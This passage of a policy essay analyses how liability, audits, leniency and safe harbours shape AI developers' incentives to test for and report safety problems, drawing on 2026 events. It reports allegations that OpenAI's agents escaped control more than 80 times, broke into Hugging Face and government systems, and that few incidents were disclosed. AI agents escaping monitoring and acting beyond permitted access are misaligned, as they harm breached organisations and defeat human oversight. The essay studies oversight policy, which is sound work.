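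Denmark passed a law in 2001 that protected air traffic controllers from punishment for mistakes they reported and kept their reports confidential. *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control* (Nørbjerg, 2003) says that the country's air traffic service received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. Reports of aircraft flying too close together, a narrower category, rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. Danish flying is unlikely to have become three times as dangerous in a year, so most of the increase is probably due to the new system. But the same law made reporting compulsory and punished people who failed to report, so the increase can't be attributed to immunity alone.

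These controllers already knew about their own near-misses, so the law only had to give them a reason to report them. Most of this evidence is weak in the same way, because it measures what people reported or how much harm followed, and very little of it measures how hard they looked for problems.

### Remedies and their weaknesses

The most direct remedy is to require the test. The developer then can't avoid a finding by skipping the test, but it can still run it badly. In the example, the developer loses $100,000 by running the full test. It would lose only $10,000 by running a token version that costs $20,000 and has a 0.5% chance of finding anything. A developer can run such a test without breaking the rule by using weak prompts and little computing power, so the rule needs to set a standard of effort. A duty to test also can't cover dangers that the rule's writers didn't think of.

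A second approach is to hold developers liable for what they should have known, as the US consumer product regulator does. Developers then gain no advantage from ignorance, and the standard can adapt to new dangers. But nobody has settled how thoroughly a reasonable developer would test, and after a disaster almost any overlooked log entry will look like an obvious warning. Given that uncertainty, a nervous developer might report everything. The authority could reduce the uncertainty by publishing a minimum set of tests and presuming that a developer that ran them properly was diligent.

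Outside audits make both kinds of evasion riskier. If auditors caught half of hidden findings instead of a fifth, the fine needed to deter concealment would drop from above $40 million to above $16 million. The companies in the White House's non-binding accord have agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of December 2026, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

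An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. For a randomly chosen group of plants, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit than auditors whom the plants chose and paid, and the plants then polluted less. AI audits are harder to arrange this way because few firms are qualified to do them, and each auditor who examines an unreleased model adds a security risk.

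Protected whistleblowers can report things an auditor may never see, including a decision not to run a test. Rewards seem to help too. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the law often entitles them to a share of the money recovered, and 14% in other industries. But a company that fears its own staff may restrict who sees test results or discourage employees from writing down their suspicions. That would make its safety work worse and leave investigators with fewer records.

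Lighter penalties for developers who report problems give them less reason to hide what they find, without forgiving everything. The best numbers on this approach come from price-fixing cartels. The US Justice Department has promised leniency to early confessors since 1993, and *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) estimates that this raised the rate at which the government detected cartels by 62% and lowered the rate at which new ones formed by 59%. Those figures come from a model fitted to 20 years of prosecutions, because nobody can count the cartels that stayed secret. Each cartel member also fears that another will confess first, a pressure that a developer with an embarrassing test result does not face.

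The main objection to leniency is that it also protects careless developers. A developer that can escape the penalty for an insecure test environment by reporting a leak has less reason to build a secure one. The EPA's policy limits this risk by excluding repeat violations and those that cause serious harm, and by letting the agency recover any money a company saved by breaking the rules. An AI rule could include the same limits.

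A safe harbour goes further by barring officials from using a good-faith report against the company, or by limiting how they can use it. Some safe harbours cover only the report, so a court can't treat it as evidence but can still consider logs and witness testimony about the events. CIRCIA, the law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, takes this approach. Others cover the conduct itself, which is more attractive to developers but much harder to defend to the people that conduct harmed.

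Outside researchers also need protection, because a developer could sue them for breaking into its model. In January, HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with security researchers, introduced a voluntary framework to give researchers more legal clarity (Johnson, 2026, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). It covers people who study unexpected AI behaviour as well as security flaws, but it helps only with companies that adopt it.

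A safe harbour for the report works well alongside an audit. Suppose it cuts the cost of reporting from $8 million to $3 million. Testing and reporting honestly would then gain the developer $0.15 million, while testing and hiding a finding would gain only $0.1 million if audits catch one in five hidden findings and the fine is $20 million. The original fine is then enough to make the developer both test and report, so it doesn't have to be large enough to ruin a company for an honest mistake.

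### What developers could infer from 2026

American policy in the autumn of 2026 sent developers mixed messages about whether looking for safety problems was in their interest. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October the White House preferred lawsuits to new rules as a way to keep AI safe, although experts said that US law might not cover rogue agents. The White House's AI task force demanded immediate disclosure of incidents and warned, in a line the article quotes, that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

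That warning followed Anthropic's own reports, so the company's search for incidents led to a public rebuke and a new demand. A company that had never searched would have had nothing to report. Officials had good reasons to be angry about false visa applications, but other developers could easily have learned the wrong lesson, that it is safer not to search.

The task force changed its approach at a meeting on 12 November. An unnamed official said the task force had advised agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for the next 12 months or longer, according to 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), a story on a Chinese financial news site. The official said the standards for taking action might be outdated and could discourage companies from sharing important information. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a newsletter from the Center for Strategic and International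 Studies, adds that the advice concerned vulnerabilities and incidents that companies report voluntarily and in good faith.

It isn't clear that the advice protects AI developers. The Chinese story presents it as an incentive for AI companies to report serious incidents. The newsletter describes relief for companies affected by AI-driven cyberattacks, and EconoTimes, relaying Reuters, says the meeting discussed operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy firms. If an AI agent breaks into a bank, both the bank and the agent's developer could report it, but the developer has more reason to hide it. A safe harbour that covered only the bank would leave the developer's incentives almost unchanged. According to Reuters, the meeting discussed possible approaches and created no new rule or legal protection.

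A memo dated 7 December made the policy more concrete. It directs agencies to spend 12 months encouraging companies to share information that no law requires them to disclose, and to propose ways of easing the liability that reporting can bring (Stan, 2026, *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months*). Companies remain responsible for fixing the vulnerabilities they report. The memo asks only for proposals, so a company's lawyers have little to rely on until agencies adopt them. An existing 2015 law shields companies that share cyber-threat data with the government, but it was due to expire on 11 December, according to EconoTimes.

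California had moved in the other direction by then. The state sued OpenAI on 16 November, four days after the task force's meeting, as ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) reports. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of unfair competition and public nuisance over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

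California's complaint against OpenAI says the company "recently admitted" to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state uses that number to argue that the break-in was not an isolated event. According to Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026), the suit claims that OpenAI disclosed only 28 of the incidents. If OpenAI had not counted the incidents, it would have had no such number to admit, so a cynical lawyer might advise other developers not to keep count.

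That advice would be bad, because the complaint also faults OpenAI for what it didn't know. It alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped, and treats its late discovery of the break-in as proof of poor monitoring. It also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by refusing to give details of every incident it knew about, and by answering subpoenas with little more than blog posts and redacted messages. If the state wins on these points, developers will have good reason to monitor closely and answer investigators fully, but a win based mainly on the 80 incidents would give them a reason to keep fewer records.

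OpenAI's position also shows the disadvantage of having no clear duty to report. GovAI records that California officials didn't consider the Hugging Face breach reportable, so OpenAI could comply with the state's reporting law and still face a lawsuit over its secrecy. A broader duty with a safe harbour would have caused the company some embarrassment, but the company would have known what it had to disclose to be protected.

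OpenAI has asked for something like this. In August it urged California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). In September it asked Congress for mandatory national rules on testing, independent assessment and incident reporting (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). A company can want such rules for selfish reasons and still be right. If only one developer publishes its failures, it looks more dangerous than rivals that don't, and a duty that covers everyone removes that disadvantage.

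A company's own promises are a poor substitute, because the company can end up worse off for breaking a promise than if it had never made one. OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including on loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that in September a watchdog group, the Midas Project, said the company hadn't done so for its latest models and may have violated SB 53. In its complaint, California likewise calls OpenAI's public assurances about its safeguards misleading. These criticisms are fair if the facts are right, but they give other developers another reason to promise less. Mills (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*, reports that on the day of the lawsuit OpenAI announced that four independent evaluators would monitor its testing before release. That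 commitment will be easier to check than most, because the evaluators will know whether OpenAI keeps it.

In the example, suppose that $3 million of a report's $8 million cost comes from federal agencies and $5 million from states, private lawsuits and bad publicity. A federal safe harbour that removed the federal part would leave $5 million, and the developer would gain $50,000 by running the test, even without audits. But if the California lawsuit led the developer to expect $7 million in costs from the other sources, it would lose $50,000 and wouldn't run the test. Federal agencies can't cancel a state's claims by changing their own enforcement policies. Congress could pass a law that protects reports in state courts too, and states could add matching protections to their own laws.

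The 12-month limit weakens the federal offer further. Investigations and lawsuits often begin long after a report, so a developer needs to know whether a report it files in 2026 will still be protected in 2029. It can rely on the protection if agencies tie it to the date of the report, but not if they merely enforce the rules more leniently for a year.

A developer that weighed all this would probably look hardest for problems that outsiders are likely to discover anyway. Hugging Face noticed the intruders in its systems before OpenAI knew they were its own agents, so a developer that ignores such incidents risks having someone else discover them. But nobody outside will notice if a developer never tests whether its model can help with the fifth stage of making a pathogen. In the example, if the chance that an audit catches an untested problem falls from one in five to one in 20, skipping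 the test costs only $0.05 million, so the developer skips it. Audits and safe harbours will therefore do the most good for capability tests and for searches of a company's internal transcripts, where the developer may be the only one able to find the danger.
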